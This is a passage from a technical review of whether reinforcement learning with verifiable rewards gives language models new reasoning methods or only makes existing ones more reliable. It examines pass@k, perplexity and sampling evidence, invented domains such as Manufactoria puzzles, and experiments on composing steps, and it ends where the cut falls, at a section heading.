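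BoxNet is the best evidence for ProRL. The gap between the two models grew from 7 points at k = 1 to 15 points at k = 16,384, so the starting model was not catching up. Wu and colleagues suggest that in such cases training may have made the model better at combining steps it could already do one at a time, or better at writing answers in the required format, to the extent that their repairs missed some formatting errors.

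*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found gains on BoxNet, this time from reinforcement learning on mathematics. After this training, Google's open model Gemma solved 30 of 100 BoxNet problems within 1,024 samples, up from 16, and lost none that it had solved before. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 9.1 to 7.3 percent, so the gains can't be explained by training making familiar solutions more frequent.

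On one of the 14 new problems, Gemma produced no correct outputs in 1,024 samples before training and 749 afterwards. By the rule of three, its success probability rose at least 250-fold. But that problem accounts for most of the 1,011 correct outputs on all 14, and the other 13 averaged about 20 each. Some of those 13 may be on the list by chance, since they were selected because the starting model failed on them, and no fresh batch of samples from that model was reported.

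Even if the starting model produced no correct solutions to a problem in 16,384 samples, that wouldn't prove that training had created the solution. ProRL sampled 16 outputs for each of 256 problems per round of training, so a thousand rounds produced about four million outputs. These were spread over many problems, but many of the problems were similar. Training can therefore turn up solutions that are far too rare to appear in a test of the starting model.

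Critics have raised two further objections to ProRL as evidence. Its starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so the comparison can't separate what reinforcement learning brought out from what that earlier training had brought out. They also object to comparing the final model with a checkpoint from the middle of training. By then, training may already have changed the number of problems the model can solve, so the final model has to be compared with the starting model. A rising pass@16 doesn't resolve this objection, because greater reliability alone will keep raising pass@16 if the crossover lies at a larger k.

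*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, and its results show why the choice of checkpoint matters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Comparing a middle checkpoint with the final one would have missed the whole rise in pass@1024. *Ring-Zero* calls the early phase an expansion of the reasoning boundary, but it also describes the new patterns as dormant since pretraining, and that description fits the elicitation view just as well.

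Four of the ProRL team's eight members, including Liu, also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, a follow-up whose conclusions are much less favourable.

### The Invisible Leash

Wu and colleagues needed a definition of "support" that isn't trivially the same for every model, so they define a model's empirical support as the correct solutions to which it gives a probability above a small threshold ε. In practice, they count a question as within a model's support if at least one output passes the checker within the sampling budget. The budget was 8,192 samples in mathematics and 2,048 elsewhere for the 1.5B and 7B models, and half those numbers for the 14B models.

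| Trained model | Solved by both | Lost | Gained | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. The imbalance for ProRL is too large to be noise, but it is hard to interpret. The counts leave out the logic puzzles, where ProRL improved most and the starting model was weakest. They also include SimpleQA, which tests factual recall rather than reasoning and accounts for 26 of the 163 questions that version 1 lost. Guessing is also a serious problem at these budgets, since 8,192 random answers would include the correct answer to practically every AIME problem. Wu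 and colleagues acknowledge that rare false passes can affect the counts.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also trained in two ways, and each version was sampled 256 times per problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks with 1,517 problems, the version trained to imitate written solutions gained 97 problems and lost 46, while the version trained with reinforcement learning gained 45 and lost 110. The method can therefore detect a net expansion when there is one. The 45 gains from reinforcement learning also deserve some attention, but nobody has determined which of them are real and which are due to chance.

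The paper's February 2026 version also contained a theorem that RLVR can't give positive probability to a correct solution that had zero probability before training. The reasoning is that updates come only from sampled outputs, and an output with zero probability is never sampled. But a softmax never assigns zero probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary language models.

Wu and colleagues tried to extend it to solutions that are merely very improbable. For a simplified kind of training that only penalises failures, they showed that K updates with step size η can multiply the probability of a solution of T tokens by at most e^(2ηTK). They argued that a negligible probability times a finite number is still negligible. That holds if the probability shrinks towards zero while the factor stays fixed, but in an experiment the probability is fixed too. With η = 0.001, T = 1,000 and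 K = 100, the factor is e^200, or about 10^87, which is large enough that the limit doesn't prevent the model from learning something new. They removed the theorem in the October 2026 revision, so the case for a "leash" now depends on the counts.

### Scoring a solution instead of waiting for it

An experimenter can measure probabilities that are too small to estimate by sampling. The experimenter feeds a solution written by the trained model to the starting model and reads off the probability that the starting model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the exact probability that the starting model would write this text. The calculation takes only one pass through the network, even if the result is 10^−100.

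Researchers usually report an average per token called perplexity. For a text of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

exp(−(1/T) × [log P(y₁) + … + log P(y_T)]),

where each probability is conditional on the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means that it was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

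Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether the base model would already write the trained model's solutions. They picked two AIME24 problems at random and, for each, drew 16 responses from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 16 from the trained model, its SimpleRL-Zoo version. They also drew eight from OpenAI's o1. The base model assigned the trained model's responses about the same perplexity as the more predictable of its own. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses.

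Two problems are a very small sample, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even from two hundred. Over 2,000 tokens, a perplexity as low as 1.2 still corresponds to a probability of 1.2^−2000, or about 10^−158, so no one will ever sample that text. The base model's own responses also have tiny probabilities, so a fair test is whether the trained model's text is typical of what the base model writes. Low perplexity doesn't establish this either.

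A sequence can have low perplexity and still almost never be sampled. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the most probable single sequence is all heads, with a perplexity of 1.11. A typical sequence has about 100 tails and a perplexity of about 1.38. The all-heads sequence is therefore more predictable than any sequence one would normally see, but its probability is about 10^−46, so it practically never occurs. A trained model that always takes the more likely option could produce similar text. The text's low perplexity under the base model would show that each step is likely, but not that the base model ever takes all of them in one attempt.

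Averaging can also hide the one step that matters. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to every token in a 500-token solution except the one that begins the decisive idea, which it gives a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.14. It would be 1.11 if that token also had a probability of 0.9. This difference is barely visible on a chart, but it makes the solution 900,000 times less probable. The individual token probabilities are therefore more informative than the average, because they show where the two models differ.

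A tiny probability for one solution text doesn't show that the base model lacks the method. If a solution has 200 places where either of two phrasings would do equally well, about 10^60 different texts express the same argument. If each has a probability of 10^−61, the base model still uses the argument in about one attempt out of ten. Scoring one text doesn't give the total probability of all the texts that use the method, which is what matters.

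In principle, an experimenter can estimate this total by drawing many solutions from the trained model and keeping those that use the method. The experimenter weights each one by its probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the trained model. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of solutions drawn, including those that don't use the method, estimates how often the starting model would use it. Suppose the trained model writes the method in one form half of the time and in another form a tenth of the time, and the starting model's probabilities for them are 0.001 and 0.002. The weights are 0.002 and 0.02, and the average comes to 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.003, which matches the true total of 0.001 + 0.002.

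With long texts, the weights differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few rare samples determine the estimate. If those samples aren't drawn, the estimate comes out much too low, and the starting model seems less capable than it is. The technique is therefore more promising for short answers, such as plans or small programs, than for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens.

### Grouping solutions by method

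The experimenter needs a rule for deciding when two texts use the same method. Grouping texts by final answer is easy, but it puts a proof and a lucky guess in the same group. Treating every text as its own method makes nearly every output count as new. A useful rule has to be stricter than the first and looser than the second, and the experimenter should choose it before seeing which model wrote each text.

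Tasks with structured answers are the easiest place to start. In the BoxNet problem that Gemma solved only after training, the blue box had to move to an adjacent square before it could reach its target. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares a pair of outputs in which the starting model's plan delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan included the extra move and delivered all three boxes. Both plans were in valid format. A program could sort all 1,024 of the starting model's plans by whether they contain the extra move. If some contain it but fail elsewhere, the starting model could already produce the move but couldn't reliably complete the plan. If none contain it, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the model produces it.

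To compare solutions in ordinary prose, Shan Yang had a language model read a right solution from the trained model and a wrong one from its starting model, without knowing which was which, and name the step that made the difference. A second reader then searched for that step in the starting model's other outputs. On 12 of 40 physics problems, the two solutions differed only in answer form or grading. On the other 28, the first reader named 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's outputs. In 17 cases, the step appeared in wrong solutions that stated it but didn't carry it through.

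This is good evidence that the trained models were using known steps more reliably, but Yang chose these 40 problems because the starting model solved them between one and four times in eight. New methods are least likely to appear on such problems. By the rule of three, finding no new steps among 26 is also compatible with up to 11 percent of such steps being new. On problems that the starting model had never solved, and where it had left some attempts unfinished, one step out of 57 was missing from its outputs.

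The readers can be unreliable. In a separate set of 143 pairs of solutions, the language model reported 80 steps that were in the trained model's solution but not in the starting model's. When Yang checked a random sample of the pairs by hand, only 10 of 26 such steps were real differences, and nine of those ten appeared elsewhere in the starting model's outputs. Without a human check, the automatic reader would have greatly overstated the novelty. The result depends just as much on how finely the reader divides the steps. Almost any model's physics solutions will include "use conservation of energy", but they might not include "apply it in the frame that moves with the wedge".

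## Testing in domains that pretraining did not cover

Pretraining text contains so much physics that it is hard to tell whether a step in a physics solution is new. If researchers invent a domain's rules, the model can't have read solutions to problems in that domain, so solving them after training can't be simple recall. Such tests are relevant to the first half of the new-method claim.

### Building an unfamiliar domain

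The experimenter invents rules or a syntax, such as a game, a rewriting grammar or, in Wang and colleagues' work, an algebra. One program generates problems from templates and another checks the answers. The experimenter holds some problems back for testing. These may be new instances of a family used in training, harder instances, or whole families that the model never practised. The experimenter also has to argue that the pretraining text contains nothing equivalent, which is usually the weakest part.

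Generated problems are often easier than they look. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which a model draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. For each proposed rule, they generated two separate implementations and compared them on test boards. They also checked that removing the rule made more paths valid, since otherwise the rule made no difference. Their filters rejected 97 percent of candidate levels because random play could solve them or too many paths were valid.

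Changing the names in a familiar problem isn't enough to make it unfamiliar to a model. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe, for instance by replacing X and O with B and W and leaving out the game's name. Models played about as well as before and often named the game in their reasoning. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, goes further by making some rules contradict common knowledge about games, so a model that relies on what it has read will be misled.

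### The Manufactoria puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind uses DELTA, Sun and colleagues' collection of generated programming problems. Its unfamiliar part comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape and the player builds a factory to sort the robots. In DELTA, the model describes the factory in text. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the robot's next node. A "painter" adds a colour to the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node and rejects one that runs out of instructions or loops forever.

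If the factory must accept tapes that start with blue and then red, two pullers are enough. The first passes the robot to the second if it removes blue, and the second passes it to the end node if it removes red. Every other branch rejects the robot by default.

The main experiment used a family called HAS, in which the factory must accept any tape that contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). The hard part is handling a mismatch. On the tape BBRRR, the second blue breaks the first match but also starts a new one, so the robot has to go back to the node for "one blue matched".

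Sun and colleagues give three reasons for calling the puzzles unfamiliar. Solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites, and the text syntax is new. They also wrote new families of puzzles instead of reusing the game's levels. And they argue that the puzzles require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming because they have only two kinds of node.

### The sudden rise

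Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The model solved none within 128 samples. If this means 128 samples on each of the 100 test puzzles, the 12,800 failures imply an average success probability below about one in 4,000.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement, because no output passed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, so GRPO could reinforce partly correct programs. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one in 10,000 passing every test.

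Sun and colleagues used this partial-credit training as a warm-up, then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved about 100 percent of the test puzzles. They call this "grokking", a term for abrupt generalisation after a long period without visible progress. They saw the same pattern with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family.

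A sudden rise in the success rate can come from gradual learning. Each training step used 768 outputs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a passing program turns up about once in 13 steps. GRPO then assigns that program an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the 15 failures in its group about −0.26. Each success makes the next one more likely, so growth can compound for a long time before it shows on a chart.

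Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They analyse a small transformer that already performs each step perfectly and only has to learn to chain steps together. Progress is smooth if the training problems get longer gradually, but if there are large gaps between the lengths, it stalls for a long time and then jumps. The model's performance can therefore rise suddenly without the model learning any new basic operation.

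### Was the method new?

The sampling claim holds up well here, at a budget of 128 samples. The other two claims are more doubtful.

A factory built only from pullers reads the tape once from front to back and remembers only which node it has reached. That makes it a finite automaton. Computer science students learn about these early, and finding a substring is a standard exercise. In a blog post about the work, Sun, Cao and colleagues describe the game as a "tweaked Turing machine" that reads at one end of the tape and writes at the other, but they argue that models won't learn tricks such as routing and buffering from standard programming text.

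That answer is more convincing for puzzles that need painters. Suppose the factory has to put BR at the front of a tape but can only write at the back. It can paint yellow, blue and red at the back, move colours from the front to the back until yellow reaches the front, and then remove the yellow. RRB becomes RRBYBR, then YBRRRB, and finally BRRRB. Few programmers ever need this trick. PREPEND puzzles set exactly this task, and when Sun and colleagues tried partial credit on them, the model never solved one. So training succeeded on HAS puzzles, which need no painters and can be solved with a textbook method, but failed on PREPEND, where the strategy is more likely to be unfamiliar. PREPEND is also harder in general, so unfamiliarity may not be the reason for the failure.

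Sun and colleagues print in full one of the starting model's failed answers, and it makes the objection stronger. Asked to detect BRRR, the model proposes to "simulate a finite state machine" and lists states for each stage of the match. Its program rejects the robot at the first mismatch, so it would fail on BBRRR. The program also leaves out the node types that the syntax requires. After training, the model uses the same approach on the same puzzle but sends the robot back to the right node. In this single example, training taught the model to carry out a method it had already proposed.

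Other models could apparently solve such puzzles too. Sun and colleagues rated HAS "easy" based on the average score of four existing models, and they report that scores fell to near zero only at the next level, for every model except GPT-5. If models with no Manufactoria training can solve easy puzzles, ordinary training data must contain most of what is needed to solve them.

Because Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, the result may not hold for a base model. The prompt contained only one solved puzzle, a factory with a single puller. Adding a solved HAS puzzle to the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on a few, would test whether light elicitation could have produced the gain.

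The model could probably also pass some tests from the start, since a factory that rejects every robot is right on every tape that should be rejected. A model can therefore be partly competent even if it scores zero for complete solutions, and the warm-up depended on some failed solutions scoring better than others.

Partial credit also gives the model more information, since the number of tests passed out of ten can carry up to 3.5 bits, while a pass-or-fail result carries at most one. The model received about 77,000 of these partial-credit scores in 100 warm-up steps. Because it received so much outside information, the gain is harder to attribute purely to elicitation, but the result also doesn't show what RLVR can do with only a pass-or-fail check.

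Sun and colleagues partly answer this, because they also taught the model HAS in another way. They trained it on three basic families, then on REGEX, a family of puzzles about whether a tape matches a pattern, and finally on HAS, which it mastered almost completely. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of puzzles about how the tape, read as a binary number, compares with a threshold, the model's success rate on HAS stayed low, although COMPR is about as difficult as REGEX. Practice on a closely related task can therefore replace partial credit as a way to get the model started.

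### Three kinds of transfer

Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA to test how far a learned skill carries over. In these problems, the model writes a program that predicts where bouncing objects will be at a given time. They trained the model on 1,000 basic problems from each of six families: rotating objects, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, several containers, and several objects. The starting model could already solve a few problems, so they used only the pass-or-fail reward. After about 200 steps, the success rate jumped to about 70 percent.

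They then tested the three kinds of transfer from Boden's distinction: exploratory (harder cases), compositional (combined skills) and transformative (a changed strategy).

| Test | What changed from training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty | New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Exploratory, easy | Smaller containers with more sides, faster objects | 50–75% |
| Exploratory, medium | The same, further increased | 15–50% |
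| Exploratory, hard | The same, further increased | Below 10% |
| Compositional | Two trained skills in one scene, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Transformative | Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near 0% |

The compositional result is the most striking because the model had solved almost none of these problems before training. Sun and colleagues attribute it to programming itself, where a model can merge two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new reasoning step. They note that skills combined much less well in an earlier set of mathematics problems.

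The transformative result is harder to interpret because the failures may partly reflect errors in the programs. Sun and colleagues believe that repeating motion requires the model to discover new regularities, but an accurate general simulator should in principle handle most repeating paths without special insight.

The argument that Manufactoria is unfamiliar does not apply to these results. Bouncing-ball simulations were already a popular informal test of language models, and textbooks cover the necessary physics. The transfer results therefore show how far training carries over in a fairly familiar domain.

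### Knowing exactly what pretraining covered

Researchers can avoid arguing about what the corpus contained by pretraining a model themselves. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar of 20 letters. Each rule replaces a letter with a string, for example b with dff, and the model can also apply rules backwards. Pretraining contained only single steps, chained at random. In the test task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and its reward depended only on the final letter and the output format.

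The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 samples. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 samples. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if ae reduces to c and bc reduces to a, it could go straight from bae to a. The whole corpus is known, so we can be certain that pretraining contained no merged steps.

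However, these problems were unsolvable partly because of the 256-token limit. At the harder levels, an ordinary solution with one rule per step doesn't fit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them. The experiment therefore shows that training produced a shortcut absent from pretraining, but not that training let the model solve problems it couldn't have solved with a higher limit.

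The pretraining data also determined whether shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two models that had seen about the same proportion of reducing steps, but one had seen more of them in a row. Only that model later developed the shortcuts properly.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one operation at a time. It used 16 samples per problem, while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024. The trained model also applied one simplification on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required it. Qwen may have already known the Boolean algebra behind the new names, but the starting model never used a shortcut it hadn't been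 shown.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* helps explain when training in a new domain works. Its models, with 100 million parameters, learned arithmetic word problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. One context appeared in pretraining only in the simplest problems, with two operations, if it appeared at all. When this context made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. At 1 percent, the model learned to solve problems in that context with up to 20 operations.

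Difficulty mattered in a similar way. Pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on those. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved it, both at that difficulty and on longer problems. This may reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with DELTA, since pretraining covers competition mathematics much better than Manufactoria. It also suggests that reinforcement learning works only when pretraining has supplied some of the relevant skills. If the same holds for larger models, the success on HAS is evidence that Qwen already had those skills.

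In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in chess. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, and the pretraining loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning well. The better-pretrained models also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

### Results from invented games and rare languages

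With large existing models, the gains in unfamiliar domains have sometimes been small. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of their hidden-rule games and tested it on 17 others with different rules. The score compares how many actions a model and people need, and a model about as efficient as people would score around 100. Training raised the score from 2.1 to 5.4. The model improved on new combinations of trained rules and on rules absent from training, and it gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside benchmarks. A 9B model didn't improve.

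Those runs had the model's "thinking" mode turned off. With thinking on, the untrained model scored 6.4 on the same games. Ning and colleagues warn against comparing the two settings directly, but testing the elicitation claim requires that comparison, and turning thinking on helped at least as much as the training did. They also checked that their rules were distinct from one another, but the rules could still have appeared in pretraining.

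Rare programming languages show even more clearly how an unfamiliar notation can hide an ability. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming problems in languages designed to be awkward, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. As evidence that these languages are unfamiliar, the paper reports that Python has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many public code repositories. The best models solved every problem in Python but at most 11 percent in any of the rare languages. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5 percent in Brainfuck from the documentation alone.

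Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) let models edit files, run their programs and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 now solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, often by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the experimenters banned such generators, it solved 29. No reinforcement learning took place between the two experiments, but if it had, the jump from 2.5 to 99 percent would have looked like strong evidence that it had taught the model new reasoning.

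A test can use unfamiliar facts but still require only familiar reasoning. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on questions about fictional worlds, so models can't answer by combining facts they already know. They may still have learned from ordinary text how to link one fact to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate using linguistic material in the prompt, and translation improved even for languages the models had never seen. They call this elicitation in their title. The models had to learn to use a description of an unfamiliar language. Qwen similarly had to learn to use the description of Manufactoria, but Sun and colleagues call that discovery.

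### Searching the training text

Where the training text is public, researchers can search it for a task instead of arguing that the task is absent. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but would teach a model how to solve it. They converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and then had a language model judge the closest matches.

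They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76 percent of their CodeForces competition problems. Standard filters for removing test problems from training data caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP ones.

A search for duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, found none. The search covered all the later training data but only 1 percent of the pretraining text. If the full pretraining text held 300 duplicates, a random 1 percent sample would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time.

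Related problems in the training data can help a model even if the exact problem is missing. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MuSR problems, accuracy on the other half also rose by about 20 points. Anyone searching a corpus for Manufactoria should therefore look for substring automata in any notation, and a large corpus almost certainly contains some. Outsiders can't search the training data of DELTA's main model, Qwen, because it isn't public, but they could repeat DELTA's experiment with a model whose training data is public and search that.

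Other tools measure the novelty of outputs. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built an index that can quickly find word sequences of any length in a training corpus. For sequences longer than four words, they found that text from language models was less novel than human writing. Nonsense is also novel, so *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines originality and quality by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, an output with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18. Neither measure can detect a familiar method expressed in new words, so a correct Manufactoria program would score highly on both even if its method came from a textbook.

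In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a model to forget a known algorithm, then test whether it can work the algorithm out again. Models failed to recover nearly half of the algorithms, and those they did recover tended to be simple. Applying reinforcement learning to such a model could show whether training can rebuild a method the model no longer has. But unlearning may only suppress the knowledge, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so training might bring back a memory of the algorithm rather than rebuild it.

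## Separating new combinations from more reliable steps

A model can begin to solve long problems simply by making fewer mistakes. If a problem takes M steps, and the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁ to p_M, the model solves the whole problem with probability

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_M.

Because the probabilities multiply, a moderate improvement in each step makes success on the whole problem much more likely. In the five-step example from Wang and colleagues, raising each step's probability of success from 0.3 to 0.7 makes solving the whole problem 69 times as likely.

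We can't tell whether the method is new by counting successes. Before training, the model in the example solves the problem 0.24 percent of the time, so it has a 73 percent chance of failing all 128 attempts but a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. With either number of attempts, we can't tell whether training taught the model to put steps together or only to do each one better, and the claim that the method is new depends on that difference.

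### Training on single steps only

Wang and colleagues tested the argument, in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, by training models on single operations and testing them on longer problems. They invented four small algebraic systems:

- Signed whole numbers in base 7, with letters for digits. FWD(ad) + BACK(ef) means 3 − 33, and the answer is BACK(ec), or −30.
- Triples of letters that add like clock hours, so that B comes after A and A comes after Z.
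- Strings of knitting moves in which a move next to its opposite disappears. Joining kp and PK leaves nothing.
- Sequences of Rubik's Cube turns, which the model has to simplify by fixed rules.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. They count a problem as solvable if a model's success rate is at least one in eight. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 samples, 22.6 percent became solvable, and the average success rate on these problems was 0.60. Luck can't explain this, because reaching the threshold takes 16 successes in 128 samples, and a model with the highest success rate compatible with 128 failures (about 0.023) would average only about three.

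Some of the gain may come from learning the operations or the answer format, although the title suggests that training sharpened operations the models already knew. The average reward started near zero, so at first the models failed most single operations, or at least failed to give the answer in the required form.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models each step of a longer problem separately, with the correct result of the previous step filled in. The correlation between the product of the step accuracies and accuracy on the whole problem was between 0.69 and 0.96. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because a high correlation doesn't show that the two numbers are close. If a model always solved whole problems a tenth as often as the product predicted, the correlation would still be perfect.

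After training, the Llama and Gemma models were less accurate on some operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy. Losses also multiply when a problem repeats a step. If accuracy on a step falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and a problem needs that step three times, the success rate on that problem drops to about 30 percent of what it was.

### When accurate steps do not add up

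Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that a model can perform every step well and still fail when it has to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by deleting vowels or repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code for each function and had it work out the outputs. They then trained it on its own correct answers with the code removed, so it had to remember what each function did.

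The second stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the model saw only the functions' names. One copy of the model practised single functions, a second practised pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third practised a mixture. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this stage. The copy trained on single functions solved about 90 percent of single-function problems, and the prediction in the table is based on that rate. All numbers in the table are percentages.

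| Functions in the problem | Predicted from 90% per step | After training on single functions | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | below 25 | 64 |
| 3 | 73 | near 0 | about 30 |
| 4 | 66 | near 0 | about 15 |

Harder inputs may explain part of the shortfall. One function doubles every character and another puts double brackets around each one, so a string of 8 letters can reach the third function with 80 characters. But most errors were of a different kind, according to Gemini-2.5-Pro, which Yuan and colleagues used to sort the answers to three-function problems. The model trained on single functions ignored the composition more than half the time, and in most other cases it misread how the functions were combined. The model trained on pairs never ignored the composition, and its most common error was getting one of the functions wrong.

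Training on pairs also helped with a different task. In Countdown, the model must combine a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks by imitation solved 17 percent of three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and including pairs raised it to 35 percent. The reinforcement learning didn't involve Countdown, so better memory for string functions can't explain the difference. A model that had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely, whatever string training it had.

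Yuan and colleagues may have created the weakness they then repaired. Llama must have seen many nested function calls in code, but two passes over about 116,000 single-function examples may have taught it to stop after one function. Reinforcement learning may only have undone this. If so, the habit was hard to break, because training the model to imitate its own correct answers to pairs of functions brought it to only 15 percent on new pairs. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the code for both in the prompt, would help check this explanation.

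Yuan and colleagues also cite success over many samples as clear evidence of a new skill. On problems with five functions, the model trained on the mixture led by 4 points at k = 1 and by about 25 points at k = 1,024. But greater reliability can also widen a gap. If training raises the probability of success on each attempt from 0.0001 to 0.001, the trained model leads by 0.09 points at k = 1 and by 54 points at k = 1,024, and its lead falls below one point only at around k = 50,000. A gap that is still growing may therefore just mean that the starting model needs more attempts than were tested.

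### What the model has to know first

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what models learned before reinforcement learning. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using invented biographies. The model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, had learned some of the facts in training, and others appeared only in the prompt. Answering a combined question required both kinds of fact. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who that person's business partner is and what the partner does.

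The model solved 35 percent of combined questions of a familiar type after imitating worked answers to memory questions and to prompt questions. Models trained on only one skill had solved 94 percent of the memory questions and 99 percent of the prompt questions. If these success rates multiplied, we would expect about 93 percent on the combined questions, so this model also fell far short.

Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the model's accuracy, and the trained model stayed well ahead of its starting model up to k = 512, the largest number tested. When the starting model had instead learned from worked answers to combined questions, the trained model's lead disappeared by k = 32. Models that had learned only one of the two skills also generalised poorly after the same training.

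The model's errors also came later in its reasoning after reinforcement learning. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the first mistake moved from an average of 18 percent of the way through the reasoning to 72 percent. Early mistakes mostly involved facts in the prompt, and late ones mostly involved memory. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to connect the two sources.

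In another of their results, however, the model with both skills improved considerably after training on just 50 combined questions, whether by reinforcement learning or by imitation. Fifty questions can't teach much, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to connect the sources. The larger training set still mattered for questions involving relations the model had never practised. On those, reinforcement learning achieved more than twice the accuracy of imitation with the same data.

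Reinforcement learning on combined problems can also fail altogether. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve two kinds of arithmetic problem, with the digits replaced by arbitrary symbols. One kind requires applying a series of operations to a number, and the other requires finding the number that the series started from. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five such parts. This worked well if the model had already been trained to imitate solutions to two-part problems, but brought no improvement if it had been trained only on the separate parts.

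Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The difference may be due to where training started. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with combinations of at least three parts. If almost none of the outputs passed, GRPO had little to reinforce, and the failure is weak evidence about whether the model could have learned to combine parts from an easier start.

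### Knowing which combination to use

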